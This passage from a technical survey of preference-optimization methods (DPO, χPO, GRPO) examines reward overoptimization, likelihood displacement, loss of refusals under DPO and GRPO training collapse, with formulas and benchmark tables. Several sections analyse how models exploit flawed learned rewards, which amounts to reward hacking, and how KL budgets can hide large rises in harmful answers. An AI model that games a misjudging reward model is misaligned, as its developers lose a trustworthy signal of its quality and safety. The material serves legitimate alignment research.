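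Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The first two are too close to tell apart, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better in tests on larger reward models with noise-free labels. The researchers selected or reweighted samples from a fixed language model instead of training a new one, so the formula remains untested for DPO and PPO.

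The same inequality, applied to the negative of the reward, shows that the average reward can fall by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. In this model, KL distance limits how far quality can move but does not determine whether it rises or falls.

### The same rise and fall offline

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in offline training. The win rates of their 63 summarization models rose and then fell when plotted against either forward KL or ordinary KL distance. In smaller tests with Gemma-2 2B on a different dataset, DPO and SLiC followed the same pattern.

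With the win rate in place of the gold score, Gao and colleagues' PPO formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, the form they had found for best-of-*n*, fit about as well. The offline results are therefore good evidence for a peak followed by a decline, but not for a particular formula.

Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse while KL distance kept growing. Rafailov and colleagues say in their main text that this happened in runs with large KL budgets, but in an appendix they say it happened in runs with low budgets, so it is unclear which values of β make this decline most likely.

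The loss and the size of the model also mattered:

- **Loss.** DPO and SLiC behaved much alike. IPO reached lower KL distances at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, as one might expect from its finite target.
- **Model size.** With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO had little or no decline.

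Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the relation between KL distance and win rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but win rate still declined. A curve fitted to one loss and model size may therefore not hold for another.

### Two models at the same distance

KL distance depends only on probabilities, so it can't distinguish a change of wording from a change in safety. Suppose a reference model answers an unsafe request with refusal A, refusal B or a harmful answer. Two models trained from it might end up as follows:

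| | Reference model | Less safe model | Equally safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.714 |
| Refusal B | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.276 |
| Harmful answer | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| KL distance | 0 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Both trained models are about 0.144 nats from the reference, but one has become ten times as likely to answer harmfully, while the other has only moved probability from one refusal to another. If refusal A were the preferred response, the safer model would also have more likelihood displacement, since its probability of refusal A falls by 0.186, compared with 0.082 for the harmful model. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behavior substantially with little KL, while other changes increase KL without affecting the reward.

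A small KL distance gives some protection because it limits the probability of the harmful answer. At 0.144 nats, that probability can't go much above 0.10, no matter how the rest is divided among the refusals. At 1 nat the limit is about 0.36, and at 4.6 nats the model can give the harmful answer every time.

Actual distances are often much larger. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models with DPO to summarize Reddit posts and measured KL distances of 44.9 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. At a distance of 44.9 nats, a model could give only responses whose combined probability under the reference model was about $3 \times 10^{-20}$. Much of the distance may have come from harmless changes in wording, which add up over the tokens of a summary, but we can't calculate how much from the total alone.

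Averaging KL distance over prompts can also hide a problem. Suppose 1% of prompts are unsafe requests and the reference model answers them harmfully 1% of the time. If a new model always answers them harmfully but is unchanged on every other prompt, its average KL distance from the reference is only 0.046 nats.

Song and colleagues also calculated how much a single response can grow. If the KL distance for a prompt is ε, the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's can be as large as about

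$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)$$

With ε at 0.144 and a final probability of 0.01, this factor is about 1.8 million. A response that the reference model gives once in 180 million samples could therefore become one that the trained model gives once in 100, without the KL distance exceeding the value in the table.

### Penalizing large probability ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization in offline training. They asked whether the problem is unavoidable when the data covers only some responses, or whether existing methods use that data badly. Their answer is that the methods are at fault, and they propose a different penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

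$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac12 \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2$$

The chi-squared divergence squares the ratios, so it penalizes large ones heavily. In the example with two refusals, it is 0.41 for the less safe model and 0.21 for the equally safe one. The values differ only because the harmful answer was rarer than refusal B. The divergence would penalize an equally rare good answer just as heavily.

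The χ² divergence, $D_{\chi^2}$, limits how much reward errors can grow, while KL distance gives no comparable limit. Let *C* be the average of π/π_ref over the trained model's own responses, which equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$. The average error on those responses is then at most $\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses.

Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), pursues the objective

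$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The chi-squared term makes the method conservative. The KL term keeps every probability positive, so the solution can be rearranged as in the derivation of DPO. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with $\log z$ replaced by $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and with the size of the margin limited.

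If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the combined penalty allows any response's probability to grow by a factor of at most about 1 + *R*/β, while a KL penalty alone allows a factor of about exp(*R*/β). With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000, ignoring constant factors.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example of four responses, two of them rare, and the table uses one version of it. In this version, the preference data happens to contain neither rare response, and the learned reward ranks those two in the wrong order. The last two columns give the exact optimum under each penalty, with β chosen so that both models are equally far from the reference.

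| Response | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward | KL penalty, β = 0.27 | Combined penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent, common | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.723 |
| Excellent, rare | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Bad, rare | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.358 | 0.259 |
| Bad, common | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.016 |
| Average true reward | 0.300 | | | 0.290 | 0.364 |
| KL distance | 0 | | | 0.63 | 0.63 |

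At the same KL distance, the KL-penalized model is slightly worse than the reference and the other model is clearly better. The KL-penalized model gives the overrated response more often, while the other more often gives the decent response that the data covers. Changing β doesn't close the gap, because the KL-penalized model's average true reward never exceeds about 0.335. If the learned reward had been correct, the averages in the last two columns would have been 0.64 and 0.62, so the extra caution would have lowered the average by only 0.02 here.

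With β at 0.1, the KL penalty alone would cut the probability of the decent response from 0.50 to 0.06 and raise that of the bad, rare one to 0.94. Huang and colleagues point out that this looks like the likelihood displacement seen in DPO.

Their main theorem concerns how far χPO's average true reward falls short of that of any comparison model π\*. With β tuned for π\*, the shortfall is, up to a constant factor, at most

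$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *n* is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from, and *V* limits the differences between their implicit rewards. $C^{\pi^*}$ is the coverage measure *C* for the comparison model. The data therefore needs to cover only that one model, a condition known as single-policy coverage, whereas the guarantee for DPO requires coverage of every model that training might return. χPO should do nearly as well as any model that the data covers well, including the reference model itself.

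The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and that the available models include the optimum. It also assumes that *V* applies to all responses, including unseen ones. This last assumption excludes models that make an unseen response enormously more likely, whereas the DPO loss does not exclude them. Huang and colleagues argue that one could discard such models in advance without losing the optimum, but concede that this may be difficult in practice. They instead use the limit on each pair's margin, which still involves only the two stored responses.

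They also tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are averages over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated long training and a small β much better than DPO did. Their best results differed by less than the standard errors, so the experiment doesn't show that χPO can reach higher quality. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β. Part of its advantage may therefore come from moving less, and a comparison at equal KL distance would be needed to find out how much.

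### What β controls offline and online

In DPO, β affects KL distance indirectly. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the DPO model as a classifier that predicts which response people prefer, with β as its inverse temperature. For the classifier to be 90% confident, the log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected responses has to grow by about 2.2/β relative to the reference model. That is 22 nats when β is 0.1 and 220 nats when β is 0.01. A smaller β allows larger changes to the training pairs before the gradient fades, but β does not limit changes to other responses.

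Rafailov and colleagues found that β was clearly related to the KL distance at the end of training. But the distance also depended on the loss, model size and training length, so a developer can't determine it from β alone.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the offline penalty weakens as the model moves. Let ρ be the change in a pair's margin since the start of training. Near the start, when ρ is small, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

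$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\rho \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\rho^2$$

The term in ρ rewards a larger margin, and the squared term acts as the penalty. If both responses are fresh samples from the model being trained, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL distance. Online versions of DPO therefore get a KL penalty from their sampling, at least while ρ stays small.

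With stored samples from the reference model, the squared term instead measures how much the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ varies among those samples. If all the stored responses have become less likely by the same factor, the log ratio doesn't vary and the penalty is zero, even though the lost probability has gone to other responses. This is the uniform shift from the earlier proofs, and it can make the KL distance infinite if some of that probability goes to responses the reference model never gives.

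Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a problem with four responses by comparing the directions of the offline penalty's gradient and the true KL gradient. The gradients were closely aligned when β was large and the model stayed near its reference. They diverged quickly as β became small, and could even point in opposing directions.

PPO, by contrast, measures and penalizes KL distance on fresh responses throughout training. Song and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to DPO, without collecting preference labels for those responses. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the KL distance fell from 44.9 to 27.1 nats and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL distance fell from 69.0 to 49.0 nats and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. With ordinary DPO, the larger model had a slightly higher win rate than the smaller one despite being much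 further from its reference, which is another reason not to rank different models by KL distance.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO, the gold score at a given KL distance stayed the same. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds more generally, a KL penalty can't explain why online training does better than offline training at equal KL distance. The difference must then come from what the model learns during training, including from the scores it receives for responses that aren't in the stored pairs.

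## Loss of likelihood in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning avoids one weakness of DPO, because a response outside the original data gets a score as soon as the model generates it. But correct responses can lose likelihood under GRPO too, and in some runs the decline speeds up until training collapses.

### How fresh samples correct mistakes

If an online update accidentally makes a bad response more likely, the model generates it more often, the reward model gives it a low score, and the next update lowers its probability. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) points out that a fixed dataset provides no such correction, because DPO never directly lowers the probability of bad responses that are missing from the dataset.

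If each response has its own logit and the scores are correct, the average online update changes the logits as follows:

$$\Delta z_y \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the model's responses to the prompt $x$. Training pushes down a response with a below-average reward, and the push grows with the response's probability.

The correction is weak at first. A response with a probability of 0.001 appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight samples. If its probability rises to 0.1, it appears in 57% of them. The correction fails if the model never generates the response during training, or if the response gets the wrong score.

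### Responses the model never samples

A harmful reply with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight sampled replies, so online training may do little to make it less likely. At that probability, a model would still give the reply about 100 times in a million requests.

Correct responses can also be too rare for GRPO to learn from. GRPO compares the responses in a group with each other, so a group produces no gradient if every response gets the same reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates that this happens in about 85% of groups of eight responses when the model solves a problem 2% of the time.

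Even when a group does produce a gradient, a correct response that is missing from it can lose probability. Suppose a problem has a common correct solution, a rare correct solution and a wrong answer, and the group contains four copies each of the common solution and the wrong answer:

| Response | Before | Samples | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct solution | 0.45 | 4 | +1 | 0.840 |
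| Rare correct solution | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 4 | −1 | 0.126 |

The total probability of a correct solution rises from 0.50 to 0.87, but the rare solution loses almost a third of its probability. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) derives the zero in the table, which means that GRPO does not directly change the logits of unsampled responses. The rare solution still loses probability because the common solution's logit rises and the probabilities must sum to one.

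Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often this can happen. If correct responses have a total probability of μ and a rare correct one has a probability of τ, the chance that a group of *N* produces a gradient but misses the rare response is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

With the probabilities in the table, the chance is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Very small groups often contain only identical rewards, while large groups usually include the rare response.

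Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts, averaged over six benchmarks. The last column shows how much the negative log likelihood rose for correct solutions that were already rare before training.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts | Rise for rare solutions |
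|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

With groups of eight, the model became much better at solving a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at all in 256 tries. Rare correct solutions became less likely in all three runs. Adding a KL penalty to the runs with groups of eight raised the result for 256 tries to 72.0 and barely changed the result for one try.

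### Reward models that misjudge unfamiliar responses

If the reward model overrates a bad response, training makes that response more likely each time the policy generates it, so the policy generates it more often.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how unreliable the reward model's scores become. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that they estimated would never occur at that point in the reward model's training data. Unsupported responses became more common as online training went on. The reward model agreed with a stronger "gold" model on 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58.10% of comparisons between unsupported ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

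More comparisons of the same kind may not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the standard procedure can miss the best model even with unlimited comparisons and training. Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse, the starting model writes 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can fit only a straight line. However much data it has, the reward model will learn that longer is better, and online training will push the answers well past 200 words.

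Their remedy retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ the current one, a pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_i(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y^- \mid x)}$$

This weighting requires no new labels and improved results in tests on summaries and chat responses, but it makes the estimates noisier, especially when the two models differ greatly.

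If people can label new responses during training, unfamiliar responses become useful because their labels can improve later training. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes a method whose online version encourages unfamiliar responses for this reason. The offline version discourages them because no one will check them.

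### Correct answers that gain too little

A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no learned reward model. Even then, a correct answer can lose likelihood after the model has sampled it and received the full reward for it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, named this problem lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training improves the objective but a correct response $y^+$ satisfies

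$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

for some small ε that is zero or positive. The definition is broader than that of likelihood displacement, since it also covers correct responses that gain a little.

Researchers tested Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH dataset, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, a high-school competition. The model generated eight responses to each problem, and the researchers kept only problems with both correct and wrong responses. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log likelihood of the correct responses, and reset the model before the next problem. The correct responses became less likely on a substantial share of the problems with the DeepSeek model, and their likelihood often increased very little with the Qwen models.

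The downward push on wrong responses causes much of this. When Deng and colleagues trained only on the correct responses, the likelihood of those responses rose several times as much on many of the worst-affected problems. But on some problems, the correct responses gained more likelihood with the downward push than without it, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average benchmark score was 39.84 after a full training run without the push, compared with 41.14 with it.

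The worst cases usually involved wrong responses that were almost right. In one problem, the task is to count the odd primes less than 30. A wrong response lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 when it collects the odd ones, so it answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in that response the same penalty, including the correct steps. Those steps closely resemble steps in the correct responses, so the correct responses lose likelihood too. The same kind of embedding similarity drives displacement in DPO.

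GRPO's normalization can make the penalty for each wrong response large. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. A wrong response that is nearly correct is then penalized three times as strongly as a correct one is rewarded.

To reduce the problem, Deng and colleagues estimate how much each token's penalty would harm the correct responses and weaken the most harmful ones. In the one-update test, this consistently increased the likelihood gains of correct responses, and did so more than removing the same number of penalties at random. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after full training runs.

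| Model | GRPO | GRPO with weaker penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 |

All five averages rose, but the evidence for better performance is weaker than the evidence for higher likelihoods. Two of the benchmarks are so small that one more correct answer on either raises its score by 2.5 or 3.3 points. Most of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain comes from five extra correct answers on one of these two, and the model did worse on two of the other four benchmarks.

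### Search agents and training collapse

A single update can't show what happens over a whole run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, followed models that answer questions by writing search queries and reading passages from Wikipedia. Only the final answer earns a reward. GRPO often collapses on this task, and they identified three stages in the likelihood of correct responses:

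- **Stagnation.** The reward rises, but correct responses hardly gain likelihood.
- **Steady decay.** From about step 60 to step 120, correct responses slowly lose likelihood while the reward keeps rising.
- **Acceleration.** After about step 120, likelihood falls sharply, the gradients become very large, the reward drops, and training collapses.

When the one-update test was repeated with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at several points in the run, an update between steps 120 and 140 made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions tested. The entropy of the model's next-token distributions, a measure of how spread out they are, also rose sharply. Response length and the share of valid searches barely changed, so longer responses don't explain the decline.

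The average log probability of a model's own samples is minus its entropy, so rising entropy is not independent evidence. The one-update tests are stronger evidence because they compare the same responses before and after an update.

The wrong responses again contained correct steps. By step 140, about 60% of them began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalized these searches because the final answers were wrong. The likelihood of the first search fell faster than that of the next action, and the model eventually began to write random tokens.

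Deng and colleagues call the acceleration a death spiral. As a token becomes less likely, its gradient grows. Penalizing a token with a probability of 0.9 lowers its logit by an amount proportional to 0.1, but at a probability of 0.1, the decrease is proportional to 0.9. Each loss of likelihood therefore makes the next penalties stronger, and these also affect similar steps in correct responses. Search results add to the problem because the model did not write them and its predictions are less certain after them.

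One proposed remedy adds a term to the loss whenever an update lowers the total likelihood of an action, such as a search, in a response that GRPO isn't penalizing. The term applies only to the tokens that lost likelihood. Without it, training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at around step 200. Training collapsed at around step 220 with a weight of 0.01 and remained stable with a weight of 0.2.

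The remedy raised the model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.336 to 0.441. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the score rose from 0.396 to 0.483. The baseline scores come from the best checkpoints before collapse, but part of the gain may still come from the longer training that the remedy allows.

The results suggest that likelihood loss is part of what leads to collapse, but they don't prove that it comes first, because a term that restrains updates could stabilize training whatever the original cause. Earlier work attributed collapse to small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, or to wrong responses with low likelihood. Deng and colleagues object that neither explains why PPO is comparatively stable on the same task, although their own explanation also involves low-likelihood wrong responses.

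### When online training makes a model more confident

Other online runs make a model more confident, whereas the search agents became less confident. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) used GRPO to train Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts and found that the entropy of the first token fell throughout training and that the model's responses became more alike.

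Tomihari's explanation is that hidden embeddings from different contexts often point in similar directions, so rewarding a token in one context also makes it more likely in others. Since the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, rewards tend to make those tokens even more likely.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren et al., 2025) tracked how probability shifted among candidate tokens at each position in a response. In GRPO runs with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, probability increasingly went to the token that the model already ranked first. Training only on correct responses strengthened this trend, while training only on wrong ones slowed it but didn't stop it. Penalizing a lower-ranked token can still raise the top token's probability through the squeezing effect, so sampling from the current model doesn't eliminate squeezing.

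A small group is also a noisy sample of the wrong outputs. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) considers 256 equally likely outputs, only one of which is valid. About 97% of groups of eight would miss the valid output and produce no gradient. If a group does include it, each of the seven sampled wrong outputs gets a penalty weight of 1/8, compared with 1/256 if the group contained every output. These seven therefore get 32 times the penalty, and the other 248 wrong outputs get none.

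Yang suggests that these concentrated penalties could lower the likelihood of valid outputs that resemble the penalized ones. But the average update over many groups that include the valid output has the same direction as the full calculation, so the distortion is random noise rather than a consistent bias. Noise can still do damage if a few large updates push the model somewhere it can't easily recover from. Yang presents this as a plausible mechanism, not as proof that validity must fall. It also differs from the effect in Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where the correct responses that lost likelihood were in the group.

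### Online and offline failures compared

| | Offline, with DPO | Online, with GRPO or PPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | The loss ignores unseen responses, and the push on a dispreferred response also lowers similar preferred ones | Rare responses go unsampled, reward models make mistakes, and penalties on wrong answers also lower similar correct ones |
| **Where probability goes** | To unseen responses, sometimes with the opposite meaning | Usually to tokens the model already favors, or across many tokens in the search-agent collapse |
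| **Signs during training** | The loss and the margin can keep improving | The reward eventually falls, unless the reward model overrates the new responses |
| **Unsafe output** | Shown, as a fall in refusals | Not tested in the GRPO studies of lost likelihood |

Online failures are easier to notice than offline ones because the responses that gain probability receive scores, but the reward can take a while to drop. In the search-agent runs, the reward kept rising for about 60 steps while correct responses lost likelihood. An average success rate can also hide the loss of rare solutions, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B. With a learned reward model, the score may never fall, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Developers could also track the log probability of a fixed set of correct responses,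 which would have revealed the search agents' decline earlier.

None of these GRPO studies tested whether models refuse unsafe requests, so none shows a fall in refusals like the one DPO caused in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. The same mechanism could still operate online. If all eight responses in a group are refusals and the reward model scores four of them 0.91 and four 0.90, GRPO's normalization turns these scores into advantages of 1 and −1. GRPO then penalizes half of the refusals as strongly as if the gap in scores were large, which could also make the other refusals less likely and shift probability to harmful replies.

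Once harmful replies became common enough to appear in the samples, training with a reliable reward model would make them less likely again. If a model complied with a request 25% of the time, 90% of groups of eight samples would contain at least one harmful reply. Online training should therefore limit the loss of refusals, unless the reward model scores harmful replies above refusals or harmful replies remain too rare to sample. Repeating the SORRY-Bench experiment with GRPO would test this.

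## What fixes reveal about the causes

Each fix for likelihood displacement also tests an explanation of it. Removing pairs whose two responses are similar should help if that similarity is the cause, and weakening the downward push on dispreferred responses should help if the push is the cause. Few of these tests isolate one cause, because most fixes also change how far the model moves from its reference. A fix can also keep preferred responses likely without making the model's output better or safer.

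### Removing similar pairs

Razin and colleagues ranked the training pairs in their SORRY-Bench experiment by length-normalized CHES score and trained only on the lowest 5%, the pairs whose two responses the model represents most differently. For comparison, they also trained on all the pairs with a supervised term added to the DPO loss to directly reward the likelihood of preferred responses. The table shows the average change in the log probability of preferred responses.

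| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not drop |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering led to more refusals than adding the supervised term, even though the supervised term eliminated displacement and preferred responses still became much less likely with filtering. Razin and colleagues tried three weights for the supervised term and kept the one with the most refusals on the training prompts, so a badly chosen weight probably doesn't explain the difference.

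A likelier reason is that some preferred responses were harmful. By the earlier estimate, at least 21% of Llama's pairs contained two non-refusals, and the supervised term trains the model to give a harmful reply on those pairs. Filtering removes most of these pairs, because pairs with matching labels tend to have high scores.

The result supports the view that pairs of similar responses cause the loss of refusals, but the filtered dataset was tiny. The training split had about 370 prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs. At the stated batch size of 32, one pass over them is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full data. Less training would do less damage whichever pairs remained. But less training alone wouldn't explain why refusals rose, so the choice of pairs probably mattered too. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, and beyond that refusals fell again. Training on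 a random subset of the same size would be a useful control.

Filtering has not helped on ordinary chat data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu et al., 2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 16.8% for ordinary DPO, 13.9% when filtering by CHES score kept 90% of the pairs, and 11.9% when it kept 50%. Scoring the dataset also took 50 minutes on eight GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes for training.

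### Training on difficult pairs in a different way

Pairs that are hard to rank can still contain useful responses. Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if its two responses received nearly the same quality rating from a language model. Their method, MixDPO, applies the DPO loss to the easier pairs and ordinary supervised training to the difficult ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} & \text{if the ratings differ by at least } 0.5 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

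Training starts with the pairs whose ratings differ most and ends with the 7,387 difficult ones, about 12% of UltraFeedback. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |
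| MixDPO, ratings must differ by at least 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, ratings must differ by at least 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| MixDPO, difficulty measured by embedding distance | 8.8% | 19.1% |

Discarding the difficult pairs gave a lower length-controlled win rate than training on them with the supervised loss, so these pairs contained something useful. But the benefit depends on supervising only a small share of the data. Raising the threshold to 1.5 sent about half the pairs to the supervised loss, and the model did much worse than with DPO. Supervised training on every preferred response also scored far below DPO. Raising the likelihood of preferred responses therefore can't fully replace the negative gradient.

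The gains also varied by benchmark. MixDPO lowered Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, from 20.4% to 16.6%. The DPO model in these comparisons was a public release, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gap.

MixDPO and CHES single out different pairs, so MixDPO doesn't contradict the case for filtering by CHES. Two answers can have the same rating but little else in common. In UltraFeedback, pairs with similar ratings tended, if anything, to have larger embedding distances. When Pang and colleagues selected pairs by embedding distance instead, which is more similar to CHES, the length-controlled win rate was slightly below DPO's. That run used a lower learning rate, so the comparison is rough. The training curves for difficult pairs show the loss, the margin and how often the model ranked the pairs correctly, but not the likelihood of preferred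 responses, so MixDPO is weak evidence about displacement.

### Changing the balance between the two pushes

Another group of fixes keeps the data and strengthens the push up on the preferred response or weakens the push down on the dispreferred one. Let $t^+$ and $t^-$ be the ratios of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for the two responses. The supervised term, DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift then have these losses for a single pair:

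$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log t^+ - \beta\log t^-\big) - w\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log t^+ - \log t^- - \lambda\max(0, -\log t^+)\big]\Big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log t^+ - s\,\beta\log t^-\big), \qquad 0 < s < 1$$

The supervised term is always active. The extra term in DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) is active only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model, and it multiplies the upward push on that response by 1 + λ. DPO-Shift (Yang et al.) multiplies the downward push on the rejected response by *s*.

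The earlier example with the gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1) shows what each loss does in one small step. The changes in log probability share a scale factor. For the supervised term, β and *w* are both 0.1 and training has just begun.

| Loss | Push up : push down | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 : 1 | −1.00 | −3.00 | +2.00 |
| DPO-Shift, *s* = 0.95 | 1 : 0.95 | −0.90 | −2.75 | +1.85 |
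| DPO-Shift, *s* = 0.45 | 1 : 0.45 | +0.10 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1.25, preferred response below its reference level | 2.25 : 1 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 3 : 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |

Adding a supervised term to raise the likelihood of the preferred response reduces its margin over the rejected one. The term raises both likelihoods equally, so it doesn't teach the model which response is better. Its influence relative to DPO grows during training, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin widens while the supervised weight stays the same.

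None of these losses rules out displacement. The displacement in the introductory example still lowers the total loss unless *w* is above 0.18, λ is above 3.9 or *s* is below 0.20.

Yang and colleagues derived the trade-off for DPO-Shift. Compared with one step of DPO, a step of DPO-Shift changes the preferred response's log probability by an extra amount proportional to

$$(1-s)\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$$

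and the margin by an extra amount proportional to

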